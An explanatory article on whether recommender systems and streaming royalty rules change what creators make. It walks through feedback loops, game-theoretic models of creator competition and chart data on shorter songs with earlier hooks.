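# How recommender systems change what creators make

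## What does it mean for a recommender system to shape what creators make?

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for each user, usually by predicting how that user will respond. These systems pick the next video on YouTube, the posts at the top of a social media feed and many of the songs on a streaming service's home page. *T-RECS* (Lucherini, Winecoff and colleagues, 2021) cites reports that recommendations drove 70% of YouTube views in 2018 and 80% of hours streamed on Netflix in 2016.

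Most debate about recommender systems is about whether they narrow or distort what audiences see. But they may also influence creators, meaning anyone who makes or releases content for a platform, including musicians and their labels, video makers, publishers and political parties. Creators need an audience, and on many platforms the ranking largely determines who gets one. If creators notice what the system ranks highly and make more of it, the system has changed what exists as well as what people see. A change in what creators make or release, rather than in what audiences choose or like, is a supply-side effect.

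### How a recommender works

Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Recommender Systems 101* (2025) describes four stages in choosing the handful of items that fit on a phone screen from a platform that may hold billions. Moderation removes items that break the platform's rules. Candidate generation quickly narrows the rest to a pool of promising items, using little computation. Ranking scores each candidate on the value of showing it to this user at this moment, and re-ranking adjusts the order for other purposes, such as breaking up a run of items from the same source.

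The system uses past behaviour to compute the score. According to xAI's *X algorithm*, the social network X uses a model to predict the probability of various kinds of engagement with each post, then scores the post with a weighted combination of those probabilities. (Engagement here means measured behaviour such as plays, clicks, comments and watch time.) For example, suppose a music service gave a finished play a weight of 1 and a save to the listener's library a weight of 3. A song with a 60% chance of a finished play and a 10% chance of a save would score 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9. It would rank above a song with an 80% chance of a finished play and no chance of a save, which would score 0.8. If the weight on saves dropped to 1, the first song would score only 0.7 and rank below the second, even though neither the songs nor the listener had changed.

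Spotify describes the inputs to its recommender system but does not publish the weights. Searching, listening, skipping and saving all feed what Spotify calls a listener's "taste profile", and ignoring a recommended song also affects later recommendations. Spotify then retrains its models on the new records. Its *The Rise (and Lessons Learned) of ML Models to Personalize Content* (2021) describes how engineers retrained the home page models every week, with new versions going live automatically if they scored well enough on a test.

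Human editors compile some of Spotify's most prominent playlists, and artists pitch songs to them because, as Spotify puts it, a place on one "can mark a turning point for an artist". An artist who writes with those editors in mind is responding to a person's judgement rather than to a score predicted by software.

### The loop with a fixed catalogue

Put these steps in order and they form a feedback loop, a cycle in which a system's outputs change the behaviour that later becomes its input data:

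*past plays → scores → songs shown → new plays → retrained model → new scores*

Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, simulated this cycle. They started from real listening histories on the music site Last.fm (366 listeners and 9,254 artists, after filtering) and real purchases on Amazon. Each time a simulated user chose an item, they took one from the recommender's top 20 with a fixed probability and otherwise chose unaided. The recommender retrained every month for two simulated years. The researchers varied the probability from zero to one and repeated the simulation with eight recommendation algorithms.

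Over time, each person's consumption became concentrated on fewer items. Users who relied more on recommendations started with a more even spread, but consumption narrowed at every level of reliance, which suggests that recommendation is not the only cause. When the model's users choose without recommendations, 40% of their options come from their own past favourites and another 40% from current hits, which would probably narrow anyone's habits. Recommendations had a clearer effect on the overall market, at least on Amazon. Barlacchi and colleagues measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every item sells equally and approaches 1 when a single item takes nearly everything. Under one algorithm, it rose from 0.71 with no reliance on recommendations to 0.95 with total reliance. Concentration changed much less in the music data, and the extra plays of the most popular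 items came mostly from existing fans replaying them.

This simulation uses a fixed set of songs, taken from the data, and only the attention each song gets changes. So a feedback loop can be strong, and can change what is popular a good deal, without any supply-side effect.

### The loop when creators respond

The second version of the loop has an extra step:

*past plays → scores → songs shown → new plays → **creators decide what to release next** → new catalogue → retrained model → new scores*

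Dean, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another*, give this a general mathematical form. They treat the recommender, the viewers and the creators as three linked systems, each with an internal state *x* that changes over time:

*x*ₜ₊₁ = *f*(*x*ₜ, *u*ₜ, *w*ₜ)

Here *u* is the input from the other systems and *w* is outside disturbances. A similar equation maps each internal state to something observable. A viewer's state is their preferences, and the observable output is their clicks and watch time. A creator's state is their decision about what to make and whether to take part at all, and the observable output is an upload or the lack of one. Treating the catalogue as fixed means removing the creators' equation from the model.

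Dean and colleagues write that most simulators treat the available content as given, and that the models that do include creators have largely developed separately from models of viewers. Lucherini and colleagues made a similar complaint three years earlier, after surveying 15 simulation studies.

The omission matters because the two versions of the loop produce different data. Suppose a singer's four-minute song is no longer recommended, so the singer makes the next one three minutes long. If enough others do the same, listeners will play more three-minute songs, partly because there are fewer four-minute ones. The retrained model will then have more evidence that people play short songs, but that evidence comes from a set of songs that the earlier ranking helped shape. The platform's staff adapt too. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*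 describes designers, users and creators all adapting to the effects that emerge, so the ranking rule may also change while the loop is running.

### Four reasons a chart might get shorter

Suppose the average song on a chart used to run 4:00 and now runs 3:00. These figures are invented, but the second is realistic, since *Why Songs Seem Shorter* (Chien, 2025) puts the average charting song on Spotify at around three minutes in 2024. There are four possible explanations for the drop, one of which is that musicians are writing shorter songs.

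**Selection** means that the same works exist but the system shows a different subset of them. Say half the songs in the catalogue run 4:30 and half run 2:30. A chart with three long songs for every short one averages 4:00. If the ranking changes so that the chart has three short songs for every long one, the average falls to 3:00, even though the songs are the same and the catalogue still averages 3:30.

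**Entry and exit** means that different works become worth releasing, or different creators find it worthwhile to release their work, without anyone altering a work. A rapper who has always made two-and-a-half-minute tracks finds that they now get an audience and starts uploading them. A progressive rock band with long tracks stops releasing music. As a result, the average track in the catalogue gets shorter.

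**Adaptation** is the case people usually have in mind. For example, a band that used to write four-minute songs drops the bridge and the long outro because of how the platform ranks songs or pays artists.

The remaining possibility is that **audience taste has changed**. Listeners may have come to like shorter songs and would now choose them from any selection. *Songwriting visuality and technological determinism* reports that some commentators blame shorter songs on the audience's attention span and others blame algorithms.

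On the chart itself all four look identical. They differ in what else ought to be true:

| Explanation | All new releases | New releases by the same artist | Listeners choosing from an unchanged menu, without recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | No shorter | No shorter | No shift |
| Entry and exit | Shorter | Mostly no shorter | No shift |
| Adaptation | Shorter | Shorter | No shift |
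| Change in taste | Shorter only if creators follow the audience | Shorter only if creators follow the audience | Shift towards short songs |

These tests are less clear-cut than the table makes them look. An artist with many finished recordings might release only the short ones. This is entry and exit, since no recording has changed, but it looks just like adaptation in the artist's discography. The effect of listeners' taste is even harder to separate out. If listeners prefer shorter songs and musicians notice, the same artists will shorten their songs without any ranking or payment rule encouraging them to. But recommendation may itself contribute to a change in taste. Dean and colleagues review models in which people's preferences drift towards whatever the system shows them, and others in which people get bored and drift away from it.

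All of the explanations can also be true at once, in which case the useful question is how much of the missing minute each one accounts for.

### The 30-second rule

Creators can adapt to how a platform ranks their work or to how it pays them. In music, the payment rule alone gives them a reason to shorten songs.

A song stream counts, according to Spotify's *How your streams are counted*, when a listener plays the song for at least 30 seconds. Each of those streams has no fixed price. As Spotify's *How is streamshare calculated?* (2023) explains, the company takes the number of times people in a country streamed a rightsholder's music in a given month and divides it by all the streams in that country. The rightsholder, typically a label or distributor, gets that fraction of the royalty pool:

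*payment = royalty pool × (rightsholder's counted plays ÷ all counted plays)*

Music that gets 0.1% of streams in Mexico earns 0.1% of the Mexican pool. The pools come from subscriptions and advertising, and roughly two-thirds of Spotify's music revenue goes to royalties. How much artists then receive depends on their contracts.

The formula counts each play that passes 30 seconds once, whether the piece lasts 31 seconds or ten minutes. An hour of listening holds 15 four-minute songs or 20 three-minute songs, so the shorter songs get a third more counted plays.

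Plays determine how a fixed pool of money is divided, so any gain for one artist comes out of the others' shares. Suppose a service has two artists, and each gets one hour of listening. If their songs are four minutes long, each artist has 15 plays and receives half the money. If one switches to three-minute songs, that artist has 20 plays to the other's 15, and their share rises from 50% to about 57%. If the other then does the same, both have 20 plays and the split is even again, so both are making shorter songs and earning the same as before.

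This arithmetic holds only if the listener spends the whole hour on one artist. A fan who puts an album on repeat while working will generate more plays if its songs are shorter. But a fan who plays a favourite song once a day generates one play a day at either length, and when a song in a mixed playlist ends a minute early, the minute mostly goes to another artist's song. The incentive should be strongest where people leave one source running for hours, and the clearest example comes from that kind of listening. Spotify said that some uploaders of white noise, rainfall and similar sounds had cut their tracks artificially short to maximise the number of plays long enough to earn royalties (Fortune, 2023). An hour of rain holds 120 tracks of 30 seconds each. This is Spotify's own account, given while it was announcing stricter royalty rules, but the motive is easy to believe.

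A service with only a search box and no recommender would give musicians the same reason to write shorter songs if it paid them in the same way. So finding that songs got shorter after streaming arrived would not, by itself, be evidence that recommendation was responsible.

The pressures from royalties and recommendations are hard to separate in practice because they often affect the same few seconds of a song. If a listener skips after 20 seconds, the artist loses a counted play, and the skip also becomes part of the data used for later recommendations. A musician who moves the chorus forward to prevent that skip may be thinking of the royalty, the ranking, or both. Spotify's Discovery Mode combines the two. An artist or label can flag a song to make the system more likely to recommend it, and Spotify takes a commission on the resulting streams in the parts of the service where the feature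 operates.

### Formats before algorithms

Musicians fitted their work to the means of delivery long before streaming. Chien notes that the 78 rpm discs in common use from the 1900s to the 1940s kept their best sound for only three to five minutes a side. The vinyl LP held about 22 minutes a side and the CD up to 74 minutes in all. Billboard's top songs averaged 4:14 in the 1990s, the CD's heyday. In The Independent's *The future of songwriting*, the songwriter Mike Errico recalls that song intros on the radio ran to a certain length so that DJs could talk over them. Morris (2020), in *Music Platforms and the Optimization of Culture*, compares today's "platform effects" with an older kind, when musicians changed how they played so that early microphones would capture them better.

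Still, disc capacity never fully explained song length. Songs of the 78 era averaged about two and a half minutes, well under what a side could hold. Chien attributes this partly to the disc and partly to the AABA form then in fashion, which is short and has no separate chorus. Songs later grew longer partly because the verse-chorus form gave songwriters more room to tell a story. Length also varies by genre, and hip-hop tracks tend to be shorter than ballads. A shift in form or genre could therefore change the average song length on a chart today without any influence from a platform.

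Recommendation might add a different sort of pressure. A disc's capacity sets the same maximum length for every song and doesn't favour one song over another if both fit. A recommender ranks songs against each other, separately for each listener, using a model that engineers may retrain every week on how people responded to the latest releases. A bandleader in 1930 could ask the record company what the limit was, but a musician on Spotify mostly has to guess what the ranking favours from how their last few songs did.

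## Why would a ranking rule change what gets made?

Economists and computer scientists have modelled what creators would make if they knew the ranking formula exactly. Most of these models are mathematical games in which each creator chooses what to make and a rule divides up the audience. The researcher then looks for a Nash equilibrium, a state in which no creator could do better by changing only their own choice.

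### Ten units of effort

It helps to start with one songwriter and no rivals. The numbers here are invented for illustration. The songwriter has 10 units of effort to divide between the opening of a song (*h*) and the rest of it (*q*), and the platform ranks songs by

*score = w√h + (1 − w)√q*

where *w* is the weight on the opening. The square roots stand for diminishing returns, since the first hour spent on an intro improves it more than the tenth. The best split is the one where moving a little effort either way no longer raises the score:

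*h/q = (w/(1 − w))²*

At *w* = 0.5, the songwriter spends 5 units of effort on the opening and 5 on the rest of the song. If the platform raises *w* to 0.7, the best split becomes about 8.4 units on the opening and 1.6 on the rest. This fairly modest change in the weight cuts the effort spent on the rest of the song by more than two-thirds.

Suppose listeners value both parts equally, so that a song is worth 0.5√*h* + 0.5√*q* to them. When a songwriter adapts to the new rule, the song's value to listeners falls from 2.24 to about 2.08. A songwriter who keeps the even split still makes the better song, but it scores only 2.24 under the new weights. A rival who adapts scores 2.41, so the recommender will show people the rival's song.

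The loss comes entirely from the difference between the platform's weights and the listeners'. If listeners also gave openings a weight of 0.7, the same change would have made songs better for them.

Every songwriter facing this rule would choose the same split. But real listeners differ, and creators can choose which of them to aim at.

### When do creators specialise?

Jagadeesan, Garg and Steinhardt (2022), in *Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems*, model that choice. They describe each piece of content as a vector *p* of *D* nonnegative numbers, and each user as a vector *u* with the same number of entries. With two dimensions, the numbers might be the amounts of rap and folk. An item's value to a user is the inner product ⟨*u*, *p*⟩, found by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. A song at (0.6, 0.8) is worth 0.6 to a listener at (1, 0), who only likes rap,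 and 0.8 to one at (0, 1), who only likes folk. The direction of *p* represents the item's genre, and the length of *p*, written ‖*p*‖, represents its quality.

There are *N* users and at least two creators, each of whom makes one item. The platform knows all the vectors and shows each user the single item with the highest value for them, choosing at random if there is a tie. So a creator either wins a user completely or gets nothing from them, however narrow the margin. Each creator tries to maximise

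*profit = number of users won − ‖p‖^β*

The exponent β, which is at least 1, sets how steeply costs rise with quality. Doubling the quality doubles the cost if β is 1, but multiplies it by 16 if β is 4. Creators pay this cost once, since copying a digital file costs almost nothing.

Creators in this game can never all settle on fixed items. If two tie for a listener, either could win outright by making a very slightly better item, and if nobody ties, a winner could save money by making a very slightly worse one. So in equilibrium they choose at random from a range of items. Jagadeesan and colleagues study equilibria in which all creators use the same range, and they define creators as specialising when that range contains more than one genre.

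Whether that happens depends on the cost of pleasing different people with one item. Take the rap fan and the folk fan again, and measure length in the ordinary way, as the square root of the sum of squares. One blended song at (1, 1) gives each of them a value of 1. So do two separate songs, at (1, 0) and (0, 1). The costs compare as follows:

| β | One blended song | Two separate songs |
|---|---|---|
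| 1 | 1.41 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 |

If β is below 2, blending is cheaper, so every creator makes the same mixture of rap and folk, but they specialise if β is above 2.

The general condition covers any set of users. Take every possible item with ‖*p*‖ ≤ 1, list the values it gives to the *N* users, and raise each value to the power β. Call the set of all these lists *S*^β. Then let *S̄*^β be its convex hull, which also includes every weighted average of the lists. An equilibrium with a single genre exists if and only if

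*max over y in S^β of (y₁ × y₂ × … × y_N) = max over y in S̄^β of (y₁ × y₂ × … × y_N)*

The left side measures how well one item can please everybody, and the right side measures how well a mixture of different items can do so. If the mixture does no better, creators can all make the same kind of thing in equilibrium. If it does better, every equilibrium of this type has several genres. The threshold β\* is the highest β (strictly, the supremum) at which the two sides are equal, and single-genre equilibria exist exactly when β ≤ β\*.

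For two equally large groups of users whose vectors are at an angle θ, with length measured in the ordinary way, the threshold has a simple form:

*β\* = 2/(1 − cos θ)*

The threshold is 2 when the groups have nothing in common (θ = 90°) and 4 when θ = 60°, and it grows without limit as their tastes converge. It doesn't depend on the number of creators, so in this model the arrival of many new musicians would not by itself cause anyone to specialise.

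Above the threshold, with two groups of users and a finite number of creators, the creators spread over infinitely many blends of rap and folk instead of dividing into two camps. They also start to make a profit. If everyone works in one genre, competition forces creators to spend all they earn on quality, which leaves no profit. With two creators and the two listeners above, each creator's expected profit is 1 − 2/β, which at β = 4 is half of what they earn. Specialising may therefore reduce the pressure to make good work.

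Jagadeesan and colleagues also ran calculations on 100,000 film ratings from 943 users in the MovieLens dataset. When creators all make one genre, that genre generally leans away from the average of users' tastes and towards whatever is cheaper to produce. Their estimates of β\* mostly fall as the number of dimensions rises, so a platform that describes taste in finer detail would give creators more reason to specialise. The calculations use ratings from real viewers, but the film-makers are hypothetical.

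The model requires many creators. They all have the same costs, and they know what users like and how their rivals tend to behave, but not exactly what each rival will release. Testing the threshold directly would mean estimating β, perhaps from production budgets, which seems hard. It would be easier to check whether new releases spread across more genres after a platform increases the number of dimensions.

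### Exploration pushes creators towards the average listener

Real recommenders don't always show the top-scoring item. They sometimes show others, partly to learn how people respond, which engineers call exploration. Hron, Krauth and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms*, build this into what they call an exposure game. Users and items are again vectors, but every item has length 1, so creators choose a genre and can't compete on quality. There are no production costs. The probability that a user *c* sees item *i* follows the softmax rule:

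*probability = exp(⟨c, sᵢ⟩/τ) ÷ sum of exp(⟨c, sⱼ⟩/τ) over all items j*

The temperature τ sets the amount of randomness. Suppose a listener's scores for two songs are 0.9 and 0.5. At τ = 0.1 they see the better match 98% of the time, at τ = 1 about 60%, and at τ = 10 about 51%.

Hron and colleagues prove that when a recommender explores with a high enough temperature, it is close to an equilibrium for every creator to make the same thing, aimed at the average user. That much exploration can therefore discourage unusual work, even though exploration gives niche items exposure they would otherwise lack.

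In the two-song example with τ = 10, making a song 0.1 more appealing to a listener raises the chance that they see it by about a quarter of a percentage point, almost regardless of who they are, so creators do best by collecting these small gains from as many listeners as possible. At τ = 0.1, the same improvement raises the chance from 50% to 73% for an undecided listener, but only from 2% to 5% for one who prefers the rival song by 0.4. Creators then do better by concentrating on the listeners they can win. Some creators in the low-temperature examples place themselves between their own audience and the nearest competitor, which Hron and colleagues call "protective positioning".

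They then simulated 10 or 100 creators competing for users from MovieLens and Last.fm, with each creator adjusting their item step by step to gain exposure. By the time the temperature τ reached 1, the creators had clustered together in both datasets, whatever the number of creators or dimensions. At lower temperatures there were more clusters. These were local equilibria, in which no creator could gain exposure from a small change, though a larger one might still have helped. For some audiences and temperatures, no stable state exists in which each creator makes one fixed item, and creators might keep adjusting to each other indefinitely.

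Hron and colleagues assume that creators are rational, know everything relevant and can place their item anywhere they like in the vector space. They think the last assumption is probably the least realistic, because a YouTuber can change a video but can't see how the change moves its vector. They argue that popular creators can get fairly close through trial and error and detailed audience statistics.

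Their main prediction is that new uploads should become more alike if a platform raises the temperature, which increases exploration, and leaves it there. This is easier to test than a cost threshold because the platform controls the temperature. The test has to look at what creators upload, because exploration also changes which existing items the platform selects for people to see.

### Specialising for engagement

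In an exposure game, a creator gains as much from a bored viewer as from a delighted one. In *Producers Equilibria and Dynamics in Engagement-Driven Recommender Systems*, Acharya, Vangala and colleagues (2024) instead model creators as being rewarded for engagement, defined as the chance that a user sees an item multiplied by how well it matches that user's taste. Each creator has a fixed budget of 1 to divide among the features of the content, so a creator who puts more rap into a song has to put in less folk.

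In any equilibrium of the model, each creator provably puts the whole budget into one feature, because a better match makes the system show the item more often and makes people engage more when they see it.

For example, suppose one listener wants only rap, another wants only folk, and rival songs have a total appeal of 1 to each. Under one of the rules in the paper, the chance that a listener sees a new song is the song's share of the total appeal to that listener. A pure rap song has an appeal of 1 to the rap fan, who sees it half the time, so it earns 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 from the rap fan and nothing from the folk fan. A half-and-half song has an appeal of 0.5 to each listener. Each sees it a third of the time and engages half as much, so it earns about 0.17 from each, or 0.33 in total, which is less than the pure rap song earns. If the platform rewarded only exposure, the half-and-half song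 would win, by 0.67 to 0.5.

The theorem also covers the softmax rule if there are enough competing creators. It assumes that every user has at least a little interest in every feature. In a simpler version where each user likes only one feature, creators divide roughly in proportion to the audience. If 70% of listeners want rap and 30% want folk, about 70 of every 100 musicians make rap.

Each creator specialises, but they may all specialise in the same thing. In simulations with 100 creators and MovieLens users, everyone chose the single most popular feature at τ = 100. They began to spread out at around τ = 10 and did so most at 0.01, the lowest temperature tried. (These temperatures aren't comparable with those in the exposure games, because the two papers scale the vectors differently.)

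Acharya and colleagues assume that creators act rationally and control their content's position, as Hron and colleagues do, and that every creator has the same budget. The proportional split is a useful prediction because a researcher could test it by comparing the number of creators in a category with the size of its audience. Finding this split would be weak evidence that ranking caused it, however, because musicians might follow audiences in much the same way without a recommender.

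Acharya and colleagues also find that users are better off at low temperatures and recommend using them. But they define a user's benefit as engagement, so their model can't account for content that people click on and then regret.

### Clickbait and quality

Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, separate the two. Their creators can invest in quality, which users like, and in what the paper calls gaming tricks, such as misleading headlines or deliberate outrage, which users dislike. Both raise engagement. In their main example:

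*engagement = quality + tricks*

*value to user = baseline + quality − tricks/tolerance*

*cost = quality + γ × tricks*

where γ is below 1, so tricks are cheaper than quality. The platform shows each user the most engaging item among those they would be willing to consume, and a user leaves if the value falls below zero. Creators know how users react and how tolerance varies in the population, but not which user will turn up. Being shown is worth 1 to a creator.

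The model implies that clickbait and quality go together. A creator who adds tricks has to add enough quality to keep the user from leaving, so the items with the most tricks are also the best made. This holds for everything creators make in equilibrium when users are identical and tricks take resources to add.

Immorlica and colleagues looked for this pattern in a survey of 1,730 Twitter users about tweets in their feeds. They used how angry each tweet's author seemed as a measure of tricks and the number of likes as a measure of quality. Anger and likes had a weak positive correlation, 0.13 in the engagement-ranked feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. For non-political tweets in the chronological feed, the correlation was practically zero.

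This result is weak evidence because likes are a form of engagement. If anger attracts likes directly, the same correlation would appear even if angry tweets were no better than others. A stronger test would measure quality in a way that doesn't depend on the audience's reaction, such as by factual accuracy.

A second prediction is that making tricks more expensive can lower the quality of what people consume. Suppose all users have a tolerance of 1 and a baseline of 0, so they stay only if quality is at least as high as tricks. No creator will spend more than 1, the value of being shown. If tricks are free, a creator can spend all of that on quality and add 1 unit of tricks. If tricks cost half as much as quality, the same money buys only 0.67 units of each. Competition still forces creators to use tricks, which leaves less money for quality. Immorlica and colleagues suggest that publishing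 the ranking formula might therefore help, since creators would waste less effort working out how to game it. That conclusion depends on users being alike, because when tolerance varies, quality can be very low even if tricks are free.

Engagement ranking can also leave users worse off than random recommendations. If tricks take no effort and a plain post has a baseline value of 1, competing creators add tricks until users are about to leave, and the value to users falls to 0. Under random recommendations, creators gain nothing from adding quality or tricks, so they make plain posts and users get 1. When users differ, either system can be better for them. Results like these have led other researchers to design ranking rules that anticipate how creators will respond.

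### Creators who don't know the rule

Creators rarely know the formula that ranks their work. In *Driving the Herd*, Goren, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2021) studied this situation by running competitions in which students wrote and revised documents to rank highly for a search query. The students didn't know the ranking function, but they could see which documents had ranked well. Earlier research had found that writers in this position tend to copy the top-ranked documents.

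The researchers used this tendency to steer the students by writing a document with a particular feature and placing it first, whatever its real score. When the planted document was very short, the students shortened theirs. Planted documents could also steer them towards one part of a topic. This is stronger evidence of adaptation than a correlation among tweets, because the researchers changed the ranking themselves. But the experiment was a small contest over search results and lasted only a few rounds. The effect might fade if students found that copying the leader didn't improve their own rank.

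Copying can make content uniform even if the copied feature doesn't affect ranking. If a hit song happens to be short, musicians may conclude that its length made it popular and shorten their own songs.

Experiments of this kind are unusual. Dean and colleagues found that researchers have mostly used models of creators to anticipate effects or design interventions, and have done little to measure real interactions. They argue that even showing that a model is wrong is useful because it helps identify what the model left out. In related research on people who adapt to automated decisions, standard models have already failed to match the changes seen in practice.

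### Why the models disagree about uniformity

| Model | What creators compete for | What limits them | What makes content uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jagadeesan and colleagues | Users won | Costs that rise with quality | Similar users, or costs that rise slowly |
| Hron and colleagues | Exposure | Fixed quality | A lot of exploration |
| Acharya and colleagues | Engagement | A fixed budget | A lot of exploration |
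| Goren and colleagues | A high rank | Not knowing the rule | Copying the leaders |

In both models with exploration, a lot of it makes content more alike. Creators may also all make the same thing in the model of Jagadeesan and colleagues, which has no exploration. This is mainly because, if costs rise slowly, one song that pleases two audiences costs less to make than two separate songs. Hron and colleagues fix the length of every vector, which roughly corresponds to letting β grow without limit. In that case, Jagadeesan and colleagues would also expect creators to specialise.

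Acharya and colleagues' result also depends on the shape of the budget, which is a technical choice about how to measure effort. They make a creator's features add up to 1, so a half-and-half song has an appeal of 0.5 to each listener. If they limited ordinary (Euclidean) length to 1 instead, the blended song could have an appeal of 0.71 to each. In the rap and folk example it would then earn 0.59 in engagement, compared with 0.5 for the pure rap song, and the result would reverse because the creator would prefer to blend. None of these papers measures how hard blending is in practice. It probably varies, since adding a rap verse to a pop song is easier than making a film that works as both a comedy and a tragedy.

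The models also differ on whether creators can switch categories. In the four above, any creator can make anything. *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (Chen, Li and Preuss, 2026) assumes that each creator can work in only one category. Creators differ in ability, which only they know, and, all else equal, prefer to put in less effort. The platform chooses how much attention to give each creator in order to maximise its advertising revenue.

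The best policy for the platform has what Chen and colleagues call an "attention cliff", where creators below a certain ability get no attention and those just above it get a substantial amount. A category with a small audience needs especially able creators to be worth including, and may disappear. Variety then falls because creators leave, even if no one copies anyone else. A researcher could test this by looking for a sudden jump in exposure among creators of similar ability, but would need a measure of ability other than views.

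Creators' work can become uniform in genre, quality or format. Hron and colleagues describe creators choosing the same genre. Chen and colleagues find that creators of different ability in the same category may produce work of similar quality. In the songwriter example, the format becomes uniform because every songwriter shifts effort to the opening. Work can become more uniform in one of these ways and less uniform in another. If a platform matches listeners to genres precisely but gives extra weight to the first 30 seconds of every song, rap and folk musicians could grow further apart in style while both put the chorus earlier.

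## Have songs become shorter, with earlier hooks?

Hit songs are shorter than they were in 1990, and the singing starts sooner. But both trends began well before streaming, and songs on the US and UK charts have stopped getting shorter or have regained some of their length.

### Five features of 303 hits

Streaming gives musicians a reason to worry about how their songs open. A 2014 analysis of Spotify data by Paul Lamere, cited by Keden and Neuhaus in *Populäre Songs als Mikroformate der medialen Popkultur und als Gegenstand des Musikunterrichts*, put the chance that a listener abandons a song within its first 10 seconds at 29%.

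Léveillé Gauvin (2018), in *Drawing listener attention in popular music*, tested whether pop had changed in ways that would help it keep such listeners. He started from the idea of an attention economy, in which attention is scarce and therefore valuable. He took 303 singles from the US top 10 between 1986 and 2015 and measured five features of each. One of these was how long a listener waits to hear the song's title, which he treated as its hook, meaning the catchy part that people remember. Four of the five features changed in the direction he expected:

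| Feature | Change, 1986 to 2015 | Strength of correlation with year |
|---|---|---|
| Time before the voice enters | Much shorter | 0.36 |
| Words in the title | Fewer | 0.27 |
| Tempo | About 8% faster | 0.18 |
| Time before the title is sung | Shorter | 0.18 |
| Self-focus in the lyrics | No clear change | – |

Intros changed the most. The average time before the vocals in a hit song fell from about 23 seconds in 1986 to about 5 seconds in 2015, a drop of 78%, according to South China Morning Post's *Do pop songs sound faster to you?*. *Has music streaming killed the instrumental intro?* (Crane, 2017) compares two of the songs. Starship's "Nothing's Gonna Stop Us Now" (1987) has an intro of about 22 seconds and takes well over a minute to reach its title. Maroon 5's "Sugar" (2015) has an intro half as long and reaches its title within 40 seconds.

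Individual songs vary a lot around these averages. If the correlations are ordinary linear ones, a song's year accounts for only about 13% of the variation in how long it takes for the voice to enter and about 3% of the variation in tempo.

The size of the fall also depends on which songs a researcher picks and how they define an intro. The Economist's *Max Martin knows how to create a number-one hit* (2023) covers every US number one from 1960 to January 2023. The average intro fell from 21 seconds in the 1980s to 12 seconds in the 2010s, a drop of 43%. The average song fell from 249 seconds to 225 over the same period. Shorter intros therefore account for 9 of the 24 seconds lost, although intros took up less than a tenth of the average song in the 1980s.

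Keden and Neuhaus found similar changes in Germany. They looked at the top 10 on the first day of each month from February to July in 2000, 2005, 2012 and 2019. From 2000 to 2019, the average time before the voice came in fell from 18 seconds to 10, and the average time before the chorus fell from 51 seconds to 34. In 2019, 57% of the songs reached the chorus within 30 seconds, the point at which a stream starts to count for payment. One of the songs, Capital Bra's 2019 cover of Modern Talking's "Cheri Cheri Lady" (1985), cuts the original's 18-second intro to about 8 seconds. The trend towards earlier choruses was weak, though, with a correlation of only 0.13 between the year and the time before the chorus. The trend towards shorter songs was much stronger, at 0.49.

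### Intros were shrinking before Spotify

Spotify launched in the United States in 2011, so about 25 of the 30 years that Léveillé Gauvin studied came before it. Streaming can't have started a trend that was already under way in the 1980s and 1990s. Léveillé Gauvin told Crane that the compact disc had already made skipping songs far easier than it was on vinyl or cassette. He thinks streaming contributes to the changes but can't explain all of them. Keden and Neuhaus raise the same objection to attributing their own German results to streaming.

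But streaming could have sped up an existing trend. The original study has too few recent songs to detect this well, since only about 50 date from after Spotify's US launch. *Catering to the impatient digital listener* (2024) extends the Billboard top-10 series to 2020 and adds Spotify's own top 10 for 2016 to 2020. It keeps four of the original features and replaces self-focus with song length. The trends mostly continued, but there was only weak evidence that Spotify had sped them up.

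I would expect that to be hard to find even if it existed.

Musicians usually release the same recording on Spotify as everywhere else, and Billboard counts streams too, so many songs appear in both the Spotify and Billboard top 10s. If Spotify had changed how people write songs, the change would show up in both charts.

### Do early hooks win more plays?

Léveillé Gauvin's second study tested whether attention-grabbing features are associated with a song's popularity. He used Spotify's streaming figures to pair 60 popular songs from 2015 with 60 less popular songs by the same artists, and measured the same five features. If listeners skip songs that start slowly, an artist's more popular songs should start faster than their less popular ones. He found no support for this in any of the features.

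This finding is some evidence against the attention-economy account, because pairing songs by the same artist removes differences in fame and, mostly, in genre. It also counts against the idea that audiences or algorithms select songs with quick openings. At least two explanations would fit both this finding and the 30-year trend. Artists may have shortened the openings of everything they release, which would leave no difference between their hits and their flops. Or quick openings may not increase plays, and musicians adopted them because of fashion or a mistaken belief that they help. With only 60 pairs, the study could also have missed a small advantage.

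A newer comparison suggests that more successful songs do tend to be shorter. Hit Songs Deconstructed's *2025 Staying Power Highlights from the Report* (2026) compares the US top-10 hits of 2025 that stayed in the top 10 for ten weeks or more with the rest. Their intros averaged 11 seconds, against 17 seconds for the others, and the songs were 12 seconds shorter overall.

However, this comparison doesn't control for the artist, and one album could affect it a lot. Ten of the 64 songs that reached the top 10 that year came from Taylor Swift's *The Life of a Showgirl*, according to Hit Songs Deconstructed's *The State of the Hot 100 Top 10* (2026). Only one of the ten, "The Fate of Ophelia", is among the 22 songs listed as long-lasting. The other nine make up about a fifth of the short-lived group, so the gap may partly reflect how Swift writes and how fans play a new album in its first week.

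Hit Songs Deconstructed sells songwriters and labels this kind of analysis and a class on holding the listener's attention from the first note to the first chorus. Musicians who follow such advice may end up copying recent hits, much as the students in Goren and colleagues' experiment copied top-ranked documents.

Many hits don't follow the advice. Gotye's "Somebody That I Used to Know", a hit in 2012, has a 20-second instrumental intro and doesn't reach its title for two minutes. The Weeknd's "Blinding Lights" has an intro of almost 30 seconds and was Spotify's most-streamed song of all time when Chien wrote about it in 2025. Teddy Swims's "Lose Control" spent 80 weeks in the US top 10, longer than any other song in the 2025 comparison, and its first chorus arrives after 40 seconds. These examples show that a song can start slowly and still be hugely successful on streaming services, though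 they don't disprove a trend in the averages.

### Song length since the 1960s

Hit songs grew longer for decades before they got shorter. The average US number one went from about two and a half minutes in the early 1960s to four and a half in the late 1980s, then began to get shorter in 1991, according to Dazed's *The rise of the Instagrammable pop song*. The Economist's *Hit songs are getting shorter* (2025) puts the average at 4:22 in 1990 and 3:34 in 2024, a fall of 18%. A comparison that starts around 1990 therefore starts near the peak, and the average number one is still about a minute longer than in the early 1960s.

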